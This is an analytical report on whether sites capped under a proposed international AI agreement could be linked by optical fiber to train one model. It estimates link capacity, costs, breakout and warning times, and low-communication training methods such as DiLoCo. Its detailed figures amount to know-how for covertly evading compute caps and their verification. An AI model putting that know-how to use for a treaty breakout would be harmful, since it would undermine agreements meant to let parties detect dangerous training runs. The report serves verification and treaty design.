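# Linking separately capped AI sites into one training cluster: how fast it could be done and how much warning it would give

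## What a cap on each site limits, and what linking would undo

A site cap limits the computing power that one facility may hold under an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). It is meant to keep the parties from training very large AI models, or at least from doing so quickly, and outsiders can check it by finding buildings and counting the chips inside them. But a state or a company could obey the cap at every one of its facilities and later link them by optical fiber to train one model together. A site cap therefore protects the other parties only to the extent that linking is slow or can be detected early.

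As of December 2026, no international agreement that caps individual AI sites is in force. Drafts exist, as do studies of how parties might verify such an agreement, but they rarely address how fast a party could link capped sites. Most of the evidence comes from related fields: a network design on paper, fiber routes that cloud companies already run, telecom carriers' delivery times, and the record of older arms-control treaties.

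### Why training takes many connected chips

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and one ordinary processor can't do it in any useful time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to train Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model.

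Specialized chips shorten this a great deal, but a handful of them would still be far too slow to train a model like Grok 4. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how long training would take on 16 H100s, NVIDIA chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. A comparison in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same 16 chips about a thousand years.

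Buying more chips helps only if they work on the same model. A hundred unconnected groups of chips would produce a hundred separate models, each with a hundredth of the training. To produce one well-trained model, the groups have to pool what they learn. The simplest way is data parallelism, which Epoch AI uses in its plan for a training run across many sites. Every site holds a full copy of the model. At each step, the developer splits a large batch of training data among the sites, and each site calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to better fit its share of the data. The sites then exchange gradients, which is called synchronization, and all apply the same combined adjustment, so the copies stay identical. If synchronization takes long compared with the calculations between exchanges, expensive chips stand idle.

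The method does not require the sites to be close together. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 NVIDIA tested a similar strategy on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

### How compliant sites add up

Suppose an agreement set its site cap at those 16 chips. A party using one site would need two years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. That is a long time to keep a forbidden project going. Without links, twenty such sites could not train that model any sooner than one could. With links, they would amount to 320 H100s, worth about $10 million, and could train it in a little over five weeks if linking them caused no loss of efficiency.

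Splitting a run across sites would add some expense or delay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supposes, for illustration, that splitting a run over 20 data centers makes it 30 percent more expensive, which would still be well within the budget of a state that had decided to cheat. If the whole 30 percent took the form of lost time, the five weeks would become nearly seven. The authors describe their understanding of the literature on distributed training as cursory. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that training over distant data centers loses almost no efficiency, but this is one of four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so it is not independent evidence that the loss is small. A better reason to take the problem seriously is that companies have already carried out runs over more than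 one building. Both studies conclude that if distant sites can pool their chips, rules that cover only large data centers will not be enough.

A treaty drafter can respond by lowering the cap until even many linked sites have little combined computing power. This becomes hard to enforce because small clusters of chips are much harder to find than large ones. The other option is to restrict the links. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research argues that large-scale training needs high bandwidth (data per second) between clusters of chips, so limiting that bandwidth is one way to limit large runs.

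### What the drafts count as one cluster

The draft by Scher and colleagues does both. Its central term is the "covered chip cluster", any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s);
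- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The last condition has no minimum speed, so two groups of chips a continent apart count as one cluster if they train together over a slow line. This matters because a slow line can be enough for low-communication training, a family of methods in which sites synchronize rarely or send compressed updates. The 25 Gbit/s figure was set above the speed of internet connections outside data centers so that a private owner of a few chips would not cross it by accident.

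The memory limit seems to be a later addition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines its cap by computing capacity alone. Scher and colleagues explain that the memory limit is meant to prevent illicit distributed training. It might help because data parallelism requires each site to hold a full copy of the model. Sites with little memory can therefore jointly train only a small model, unless the developer splits the model across sites, which makes every site wait on the others in the middle of each calculation.

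Unlike a site cap, the 16-chip limit applies only outside monitored facilities. Larger clusters must be in facilities that the parties have declared to the agreement's technical body, and these may hold far more than 16 chips. There the agreement relies on continuous checks of what the chips are doing, the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the technical body's power to restrict bandwidth between chips, or between chips and their data center's network.

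Whether linking itself breaks the draft agreement therefore depends on whether the sites are declared. Connecting two undeclared sets of chips that together exceed the limit is a breach, because Article V allows small stockpiles to stay outside declared facilities only if nobody has "aggregated or networked" them into a covered cluster. A fiber link between two declared facilities looks permissible unless the technical body has restricted it. If the link is permissible, the breach comes only with the forbidden run. The parties would probably still have to report the link, since their registers of clusters must include the "associated interconnects" and be updated at least every 90 days.

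Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, come closer to an actual site cap. They count a data center as unauthorized if it exceeds "a maximum computing capacity limit or networking limit" in an agreement, but they don't propose a number for either. They also suggest that chips or networking cards could report automatically when too many chips are connected together, and they concede that observation from outside is weaker when a party spreads its computing power over several smaller sites. They include the location of large facilities among the things an agreement might restrict, and a rule that capped sites must be at least a stated distance apart would be one such restriction. Keep the Future Human, an online policy proposal, would cap groups of connected chips instead of sites. Each chip would have a hardware-enforced list of the other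 chips it may connect to, and the lists would limit the size of any group that can communicate.

A cap on each site has to define "site", and existing definitions disagree. In its database of large facilities, Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them. A US bill, published by Senator Sanders's office as *AI Data Center Moratorium*, would halt construction of new domestic AI data centers, and its definition of a data center includes "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common control. If "connected" includes connected by fiber, two sites in different states could be one data center under the bill, though the drafters may have meant only neighboring plots. A cap that defined sites by connection would make the link itself a violation, while one that defined them by proximity would allow distant sites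 to be linked until they trained something forbidden.

### The fiber between sites

Long-distance links run over optical fiber, thin strands of glass that carry data as light. Carriers generally use fibers in pairs, with one fiber for each direction of traffic. Each fiber can carry many colors of light at once, and each color is a separate channel called a wavelength. Carriers sell single wavelengths as private channels of, for example, 400 Gbit/s. Epoch AI assumes that every fiber pair carries 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, or 51.2 terabits (trillion bits) per second. One 400 Gbit/s wavelength has 16 times the bandwidth threshold in the MIRI draft, and a full pair has about 2,000 times that threshold. Crossing the legal threshold would therefore take very little fiber, though useful training may take much more.

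Much of the fiber is already in the ground. Permits and digging make up most of the cost of a new route, so builders put in more fibers than they need at the time, and a land route can hold thousands. A fiber with no equipment attached is called dark fiber because it carries no signal. According to *What is dark fiber*, a guide from the carrier Arelion, owners keep such fibers in reserve or sell them to others who need high capacity between two places. Using one over a long distance requires lasers, transponders (devices that turn a computer's electrical signals into light and back) and amplifiers along the way.

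The amplifiers are necessary because light fades as it travels. On land they are housed in amplifier huts, small powered buildings beside the route. In Miller (2025), *The Podcast Goes Dark! (Dark Fiber, That is)*, an interview from the telecom research firm TeleGeography, fiber development veteran Todd Chapman says the huts are 80 to 100 km apart. IEEE's *Optical fiber networks* gives 60 to 100 km. Two sites 1,000 km apart would therefore need between 9 and 16 huts, and two sites 50 km apart might need none. The need for huts is one reason to expect longer links to take more time. It matters less where a working route exists, because the huts are already built and powered, and a newly lit fiber needs only its own amplifiers inside them.

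### Breakout time and warning time

Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for a party's attempt to create artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) before anyone can stop it. Applied to capped sites, breakout time runs from the decision to break the agreement until a model trained on the joined sites exists. It is a sum:

**breakout time = linking time + time to make the joined system work + training time**

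Linking time ends when the links carry training traffic, but engineers must then get the sites to work as one cluster. Epoch AI notes that saving a run's state, scheduling work and synchronizing it are more complex across many sites, and that each link adds a possible point of failure. Engineers can do some of this work while the links are being built, so adding its duration to the linking time can overstate the total.

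What matters to the other parties is how much of that time remains once they know:

**warning time = breakout time − delay before detection**

The delay is measured from the same decision. Parties that notice the first digging crew have nearly the whole breakout time as warning, while those that notice only once the joined sites have begun to train have at most the remaining training time. If the delay is longer than the breakout time, the model is finished before anyone outside knows of the attempt. Wasil and colleagues want detection to come before a nation gains "any meaningful unauthorized advantage", so a warning time barely above zero would not satisfy them. How much warning is enough depends on the response window, which is the longest delay after which others can still act effectively, and on any notice of withdrawal that the agreement requires.

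Training time is the easiest term to bound. For a given model and amount of arithmetic, joining N equal sites cuts training time by at most a factor of N, because N sites perform at most N times as many operations per second and synchronization can only lower that rate. The following figures show the bound for sites of 16 H100s and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, with the illustrative 30 percent penalty beside it.

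| Sites joined | Training time with no loss | Training time if 30% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 days | (no links needed) |
| 2 | 365 days | 475 days |
| 20 | 37 days | 47 days |
| 100 | 7 days | 9 days |

Adding a second site shortens training by up to a year, whereas going from 20 sites to 100 shortens it by about a month. So with many sites, the other two terms can easily make up most of the total. If linking 20 sites took two months, it would take longer than the training.

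This assumes that the party starts without links, but many owners will already have them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. A site cap might increase demand for links. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get the power, and its *AI data centers* shows that the record power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A cap would end that growth and leave owners with many smaller sites, which they would have ordinary commercial reasons to connect, such as backing up data and serving customers.

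If links with enough capacity already exist for lawful business, linking the sites takes almost no time, because the slow step of building the links was finished before anyone decided to break the agreement. Even if other parties knew about every cable, they would learn only that a fast breakout was possible, not when one might begin. Their warning time would be limited to the time needed to get the joined system working and train the model.

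## A 23-site network on paper: how much capacity the links must carry

How long it takes to link two sites depends a good deal on how much data the link must carry. Two fiber pairs in an existing cable may need only a lease and some equipment, while a hundred pairs may need a new trench. The most detailed public estimate of the capacity needed comes from Epoch AI's October 2025 plan for a 10-gigawatt (GW) training run. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov wrote it to find out whether companies could get around power shortages by spreading a run over many places, but a treaty party with capped sites would face the same engineering problem.

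Epoch AI calls this decentralized training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) proposes "distributed training" for runs like this one, in which a single organization coordinates distant sites. The single-organization case is also the one that matters for a site cap.

The plan starts from 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Each plant would have a data center nearby, and 4,800 km of fiber would join the data centers in a ring. Together they would hold about 3.7 million chips, enough to perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines using them to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is a deliberate stress test, since in practice developers would spend much of that computing on generating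 synthetic data and on reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread across sites.

### From the batch to a quarter of a second

Under data parallelism, the sites synchronize once per batch, so the time available for synchronization depends on how long a batch takes. Larger batches take longer and leave more time, but beyond a "critical batch size" the extra data hardly improves each update. Epoch AI extrapolates from 2025 work by Bergsma and colleagues, in which the critical size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, and arrives at 1.1 billion tokens. The rest is division:

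- 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates
- 100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

Epoch AI then allows synchronization to add at most 5 percent, or about 250 milliseconds. Even if every chip sat idle during every exchange, the run would take 105 days instead of 100.

The plan can span 4,800 km only because its batches are very large, and the batch size is its least certain number. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the 72-trillion-parameter model needed batches that small, each update would take less than 0.3 seconds and the 5 percent allowance would shrink to 14 milliseconds. Light takes longer than that to travel 4,800 km through glass, so adding fiber would not help.

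### Delay and capacity

The 250 milliseconds must cover both the time a signal takes to travel and the time it takes to push all the data into the fiber.

Travel time is the smaller part. A signal in ordinary fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, so 4,800 km takes 24 milliseconds. Switching equipment adds about 28 microseconds per site, or less than a millisecond for the whole ring.

The volume of data depends on how the sites combine their gradients. In Epoch AI's plan, each site cuts its gradient into pieces and passes them around the ring in both directions. Each site adds its own numbers to a piece before passing it on, and the finished sums then travel to every site. During one exchange, every link carries roughly one full copy of the gradient each way. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the gradient for 72 trillion parameters is about 1.1 petabits (a petabit is a thousand terabits).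 A link of 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds to carry that much data. Including travel time, Epoch AI puts the total at about 220 milliseconds, which is within the allowance.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Nearly all of that capacity is needed because the gradient is so large. Doubling the length of every route in the ring would add 24 milliseconds to the exchange, which would still fit in the time allowed.

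The links must carry so much data mainly because of the model's total parameter count. Epoch AI's model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, here 4 trillion of 72 trillion parameters. The arithmetic per token depends on the 4 trillion, but the sites must exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. A conventional "dense" model with 4 trillion parameters would need about as much computing per token but only an eighteenth of the link capacity.

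### 120 fiber pairs, and what they cost

Carrying 6 petabits per second takes about 120 fiber pairs, each with 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s. Cisco already sells modules, small plug-in transmitters and receivers, that carry 800 Gbit/s for more than 1,000 km on amplified lines, and the average hop in Epoch AI's ring is only about 210 km. Fitting 64 such channels on one fiber is more demanding. According to Lightwave's *Coherent* (2025), a report on a new module from the company Coherent, a fiber carries 32 terabits per second in the band that existing modules use and 64 when a second band is added. Epoch AI's figure of 51.2 terabits per second per fiber therefore requires equipment for both bands. With one band, the ring would need nearly 190 pairs.

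Epoch AI prices the network as follows.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Underground installation | about $53,000 per km | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing | about $6,700 per km | $32 million |
| Switches | about 240 per site, at just over $20,000 each | $120 million |
| Total | | about $410 million |

Building the 23 data centers would cost about $90 billion, and the network would add less than 1 percent to that. The chips would cost about another $150 billion.

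This leaves out the modules needed at both ends of each channel, which total about 353,000 for 23 links with 120 pairs each and 64 channels per pair. Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) forecasts that the whole industry will ship just over 200,000 modules of this kind in 2026, for a little over $1 billion. That implies a price of roughly $5,000 each, or about $1.8 billion for the ring. Epoch AI also excludes amplifiers, which it estimates at $500 to $1,000 per km, or at most $4.8 million. If that figure is for one pair, it looks too low, because each pair needs its own amplifiers and 120 pairs would cost about $290 million to $580 million.

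With these items included, the network would cost about $2.5 billion, nearly 3 percent of the construction cost. Epoch AI's conclusion that money is no obstacle still clearly holds. The number of modules is a bigger obstacle to building quickly, since one such network would use more than a year of the forecast supply. The long-reach versions have only recently become available in volume, and began shipping for their first large deployments between AI sites in early 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026).

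Installation accounts for almost nine-tenths of the cost of the fiber route, so a party that has to dig saves almost nothing by needing fewer fibers. A party can avoid the installation cost by using fibers already in the ground, but only if it needs few enough that an owner can spare them.

### Two sites and a trillion parameters

A party breaking a site cap might need much less than this. Suppose it has two sites and wants to train a model with 1 trillion parameters. The following calculations apply Epoch AI's method to that case, but Epoch AI did not publish them.

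With two sites there is no need for a ring. Each sends its whole gradient to the other, and both add the two together. At 2 bytes per parameter, that is 16 terabits in each direction. If a batch still takes 4.8 seconds and synchronization may still add 5 percent, the sites have 0.24 seconds for the exchange:

**16 terabits ÷ 0.24 seconds ≈ 67 terabits per second**

One fiber pair carries 51.2 terabits per second, so the link needs two pairs, together carrying 84 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s. Distance hardly changes the required capacity. At 1,000 km the signal takes 5 milliseconds to arrive, which raises the requirement to 68 terabits per second. The 168 modules would cost less than $1 million at the price implied by Cignal AI's forecast and are a tiny part of a year's supply.

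More generally, the capacity needed in each direction is:

**parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (time allowed for synchronization − travel time)**

As long as travel time is short and a batch takes the same time, the required capacity rises in proportion to the number of parameters. The table leaves out travel time and uses the same 0.24 seconds throughout.

| Parameters | Data per exchange, each way | Capacity, each way | Wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s | Fiber pairs |
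|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.6 terabits | 6.7 Tbit/s | 9 | 1 |
| 340 billion | 5.4 terabits | 23 Tbit/s | 29 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 16 terabits | 67 Tbit/s | 84 | 2 |
| 10 trillion | 160 terabits | 667 Tbit/s | 834 | 14 |
| 72 trillion | 1,152 terabits | 4,800 Tbit/s | 6,000 | 94 |

Epoch AI's figure of 120 pairs is higher than the 94 in the last row because its capacity of 6 petabits per second allows for the travel time and a margin.

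### How firm the two-pair figure is

The result of two pairs depends on several assumptions, and most of the realistic changes to them make the link smaller.

The 5 percent allowance is a choice. With a single pair, each exchange would take 0.31 seconds and slow the run by 6.5 percent, which would matter little to a party racing to finish a forbidden model. But a party whose equipment used only one band would need three pairs to stay within 5 percent.

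The estimate also assumes that the chips stop computing during the exchange. Epoch AI calls this pessimistic, since a site can start sending the gradient for one part of the model while it is still calculating the rest. If the exchange overlapped completely with the calculations, it could take the full 4.8 seconds, and the link would need only 3.3 terabits per second, or five wavelengths. A real run could not overlap them completely, because the first part of each step produces no gradient to send. A well-organized run would therefore need between five and 84 wavelengths.

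Sending fewer bits per parameter would help too. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a 1,000 km link and found that sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 tripled the number of values each wavelength could carry, with almost no loss in quality. At that rate, one pair would be ample for a trillion parameters. However, the simulation used a toy model with 22,000 parameters, and its sites synchronized only after many steps, which reduces the load on the link far more than compression does.

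The required capacity depends most on the 4.8 seconds allowed for each update. Epoch AI derived that figure for a far larger run, and a 1-trillion-parameter model would need fewer updates. With Epoch AI's other ratios (18 total parameters for each active one, 500 training tokens per active parameter, and batches that grow with the square root of the data), training would take about 214,000 updates. At 4.8 seconds each, the pace that requires the two pairs, the run would take 12 days and need about 16 megawatts of chips, or 8 at each site. If the party accepted a 100-day run, it could use fewer chips. Each update would then take 40 seconds, and 8 terabits per second, or ten wavelengths, would be enough.

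Very small sites need much less link capacity. Suppose 20 sites of 16 H100s each, the limit in the MIRI draft, trained a dense model together with 10²⁴ FLOP over five weeks. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would have about 90 billion parameters and would barely fit in each site's memory. Each update would take nearly a minute, and each link would need about 0.5 terabits per second, less than a single 800 Gbit/s wavelength carries. A low site cap therefore has an awkward side effect, because sites with less computing power process batches more slowly and so need less link capacity. But it also forces a party to join many more sites to assemble much computing power.

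### Tests over real distance

NVIDIA's 1,000 km test came close to the two-site case. Its engineers trained Nemotron-4 340B, a 340-billion-parameter model, first on 3,072 chips in an Oracle data center in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between that site and another Oracle data center in Ashburn, Virginia. The split run achieved over 96 percent of the single-site throughput. Utilization, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that went into training, fell from 51 to 49 percent.

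Three techniques kept the loss small. Each data center first combined the gradients from its own chips, so only the combined result had to cross the long link. Communication that cannot tolerate delay stayed inside each building. The sites also split the long-distance exchange into chunks that traveled while the chips kept computing, an overlap that Epoch AI left out of its calculation.

A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel to the other site and back, about twice the time expected for 1,000 km of fiber. The fiber probably didn't follow a straight line, as it rarely does, and equipment along the way may have added delay. The longer delay barely affected the run.

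NVIDIA does not state the capacity of the link, so the test cannot confirm the table's figure of 23 terabits per second for a model of this size. The test also does not show how long linking takes, since both sites belonged to one cloud provider and a route between them presumably existed already. It is relevant to the second term of breakout time, the work of getting the joined sites to train as one, because NVIDIA has built support for such runs into Megatron-Core, its library for training large models. A party would therefore not have to invent the software.

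Companies have since made training across buildings routine at much larger scale, though over shorter distances. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, report that Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 chips across several buildings since Llama 4. Meta uses data parallelism between the buildings, as in Epoch AI's plan, and does nearly all of the data exchange while the chips are calculating. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which also describes a cluster of that size, gives the same reason as Li and colleagues for choosing data parallelism, which is that it copes best with delay. Meta's buildings are only about 10 km apart, but Li and colleagues are preparing for regions more than 200 km apart.

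Long links lose more data packets, and replacing each lost packet takes a round trip. Epoch AI expects about one retransmission per exchange and ignores it, but simulations by Li and colleagues suggest that losses can matter. They observed loss rates between Meta's regions more than 20 times as high as inside its buildings. In their simulation, raising the delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, roughly that of 200 km of fiber, made each training step 7 percent longer when no packets were lost and 30 percent longer when 0.02 percent were lost. A newly lit link that loses packets could therefore slow a run considerably until engineers fix it or adapt the software.

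They also found that data parallelism is not always the best choice for mixture-of-experts models, because of the extra gradients. In a test with 128 chips, a low-capacity link and a model with 128 experts, training ran 49 percent faster when each site held different layers of the model and passed on intermediate results. This method is more sensitive to delay and lost packets, but it means the capacity figures for data parallelism are not a minimum for every kind of model.

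One simulation contradicts all this. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) puts the best distance between two clusters at 10 to 100 km. Training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 H100-class chips took about 26 times as long with the clusters 1,000 km apart as with them side by side. In a smaller setup, doubling the link's capacity made almost no difference. The authors work for Corning, which makes optical fiber, and they recommend hollow-core fiber, in which signals travel faster.

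NVIDIA's engineers measured a loss of less than 4 percent over the same distance, so the simulation's result does not hold for every way of running such a job. The difference probably comes from the size of the messages. In the simulation, the sites exchange gradients layer by layer, so the delay recurs many times in every training step. Papavasileiou and colleagues leave bundling gradients into larger messages to future work. A party that ran a program written for one building across 1,000 km, without adapting it, might see something like their result. A party that used software designed for distance, which is now easy to get, should come much closer to NVIDIA's.

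### Why companies still prefer one campus

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get the power, even though linking distant sites costs so little. One reason is that multiple sites add complexity and points of failure. They also require many sets of permits and compliance with different regulations, and the builder must find skilled workers and materials in each place. Fiber that crosses state lines needs permits of its own, which Epoch AI expects to be complex to arrange. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any scheme that works across distant sites, while a future scheme that needs much more communication might work only on a campus. Crusoe, a data center developer, has designed its Wyoming site to grow from 1.8 GW to 10 GW.

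Power supply, however, favors splitting a cluster across several sites. Connection requests above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process in the United States, and utilities hesitate to build for a single very large customer that may go bankrupt. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) argue in *Pooling Europe's compute* that in Europe, too, utilities commit more readily to several smaller sites, and that requests for those sites can move through different national queues at the same time. The paper also calls on European governments to survey cross-border fiber and make it easier to connect AI sites to it. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer linked sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts and notes that Microsoft already plans a network for training across regions.

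A site cap would rule out the large campus, so most of Epoch AI's objections to spreading out would no longer apply. The need for permits for new fiber would still matter, but only where a party has to lay new cable. It is also the only item on Epoch AI's list that directly affects how long linking takes.

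## Training with rare synchronization: when a thin link is enough

Training a trillion-parameter model across sites requires two fiber pairs between them only if the sites synchronize after every batch. Low-communication training lets them synchronize less often. Most current versions descend from DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023.

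In DiLoCo, all sites start with identical copies of the model. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, often 30 to 100, without contacting the others. It then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The sites average these changes and use the average to update the shared model, usually with momentum, so part of the earlier updates carries over into the new one. Every site then repeats the process from the updated model.

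Each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism, because the sites still send one number per parameter, but exchanging only once every 100 local steps cuts total traffic by a factor of 100. However, the sites' copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several drifted models can be worse than a model trained in one place. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the 2023 experiments went up to 500 local steps with only a small loss. But early tests covered models of at most 1.1 billion parameters, so they provided little evidence about large ones.

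### Ten seconds in every 500

Suppose two sites train a model with 1 trillion parameters and are linked by four 400 Gbit/s wavelengths. Each step takes 5 seconds, and once every 100 steps the sites exchange 16 bits per parameter, or 16 terabits each way.

- 16 terabits ÷ (4 × 0.4 terabits per second) = 10 seconds per exchange
- 100 steps × 5 seconds = 500 seconds of training between exchanges
- 10 ÷ 500 = 2 percent overhead

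Exchanging gradients after every batch required about 67 terabits per second, roughly 40 times what these four wavelengths carry. Distance adds a few milliseconds, which is negligible in a 10-second exchange.

The party could manage with a single wavelength. Each exchange would then take 40 seconds, and the exchanges would add 8 percent to the run's duration. If the sites also cut each number they send from 16 bits to 4, each exchange would again take 10 seconds.

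Reddy's simulation of a 1,000 km link gives a comparable answer. One of his wavelengths carries 52 billion 16-bit values per second, so four would carry a trillion values in just under 5 seconds. That is half the time in the example because his wavelengths are about twice as fast. He also found that training a toy model coped with missing 2 percent of the exchanges, though this may not hold for a large model. Engineers normally design long links to work 99.999 percent of the time. Corrupted data did more harm than missing data. The compressed updates contain a few numbers that set the scale for a whole block of values, and an error rate of one in a million in those numbers was enough to ruin a run with a much larger, 70-million-parameter language model.

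### Sending the update in pieces

Plain DiLoCo leaves the link idle most of the time and needs its full capacity at each synchronization. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. In the example above, they could spread the 16 terabits over the full 500 seconds, which takes 32 Gbit/s. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes 8 Gbit/s, a fiftieth of one wavelength's capacity.

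Sending the model in fragments seems to be necessary if sites are to keep training during the exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters in which the sites kept training during the exchange but sent the whole model at once. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

Streaming still makes all sites keep pace with the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this constraint. Sites send fragments to a central synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared model. It waits for a minimum number of sites, as few as one, gives the others a short extra period to report, and then updates the fragment. If a site fails or its link slows down, the others carry on. In a simulation of 1.2 million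 chips with frequent failures, eight groups using this method spent 88 percent of their time on useful training, compared with 58 percent for ordinary data parallelism, even when it could drop failed chips and continue with the rest.

Sites can also join a training run that is already under way. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and added up to twelve more for part of the run. Training took 62 percent as long as it did without the extra groups, and benchmark scores barely changed. Ordinary data parallelism with the same additions took 80 percent as long. A party with twenty sites could therefore start training on the first two and add the others as their links came up. This could shorten breakout time because linking and training would partly overlap.

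### How far an update can shrink

Sending fewer bits works well up to a point. In tests by Douillard and colleagues on a 2-billion-parameter model, cutting from 16 bits per value to 4 raised the loss (the model's error in predicting unseen text) by only 0.09 percent. Cutting to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent, which made the model useless.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compressed updates much further by leaving out most of the values. Each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made the update about 146 times smaller than it would be at 32 bits per parameter. Each participant also saved what it left out and added it to its next update, a technique called error feedback. Error feedback is probably a large part of why 2 bits were enough here but not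 in the other test.

### What rare synchronization costs in quality

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison with ordinary training in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of many sizes both ways on the same amount of data, with 30 local steps between exchanges in the rarely synchronized runs. For models up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best settings for each method, then used those results to predict the settings for larger models. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with rare synchronization than with ordinary data parallelism.

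| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More sites make the result worse, and larger models make the penalty smaller. With two sites it disappears at a few billion parameters.

Loss falls slowly as computing grows, so even a small difference in loss can represent a lot of computing. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, offsetting a 0.3 percent increase in loss takes about 6 percent more computing, and offsetting a 1.1 percent increase takes about 25 percent more. Epoch AI reads the same data a little more pessimistically. It estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing, and that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as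 one.

Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of about 1.8 for twenty sites. The twenty sites of 16 H100s that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five weeks would then need more than nine weeks to train an equally good model. That estimate is probably too high for a model of 90 billion parameters, because the penalty shrinks as models get larger, but nobody has published a controlled test at that size.

Douillard and colleagues found no clear penalty with eight groups of chips. At 9 billion parameters, their model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. Their new method averages the length and direction of the groups' updates separately. The updates point in very different directions, so a plain average comes out too short, and the shortfall grows with the number of groups. Even so, going from eight groups to sixteen lowered a 2-billion-parameter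 model's image score from 37.6 to 33.6, while its text score stayed the same. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) likewise describes the loss of efficiency with more sites or more local steps as an obstacle to scaling.

A party would also have to find good settings, which adds to the time between linking the sites and training on them. Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026), in *DistP*, note that the best settings can shift when the number of sites or local steps changes, and that tuning takes more compute as models grow. Their rules for carrying settings over from a small model worked up to 823 million parameters, the largest size they tried. With the momentum that DiLoCo normally uses, a change in the number of local steps could still require new tuning. Charles and colleagues, however, found that the best step size for the shared update, one of the settings that DiLoCo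 adds, depended on the number of sites and local steps but hardly at all on model size. Engineers could therefore tune it on small models while they waited for the links.

### Runs over real distance

Most of these results come from experiments that simulated the distance between sites or left it out. But Douillard and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread over four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one place. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower, though they call this comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large run that way would have arranged for more bandwidth. The comparison covers speed, not the quality of the finished model.

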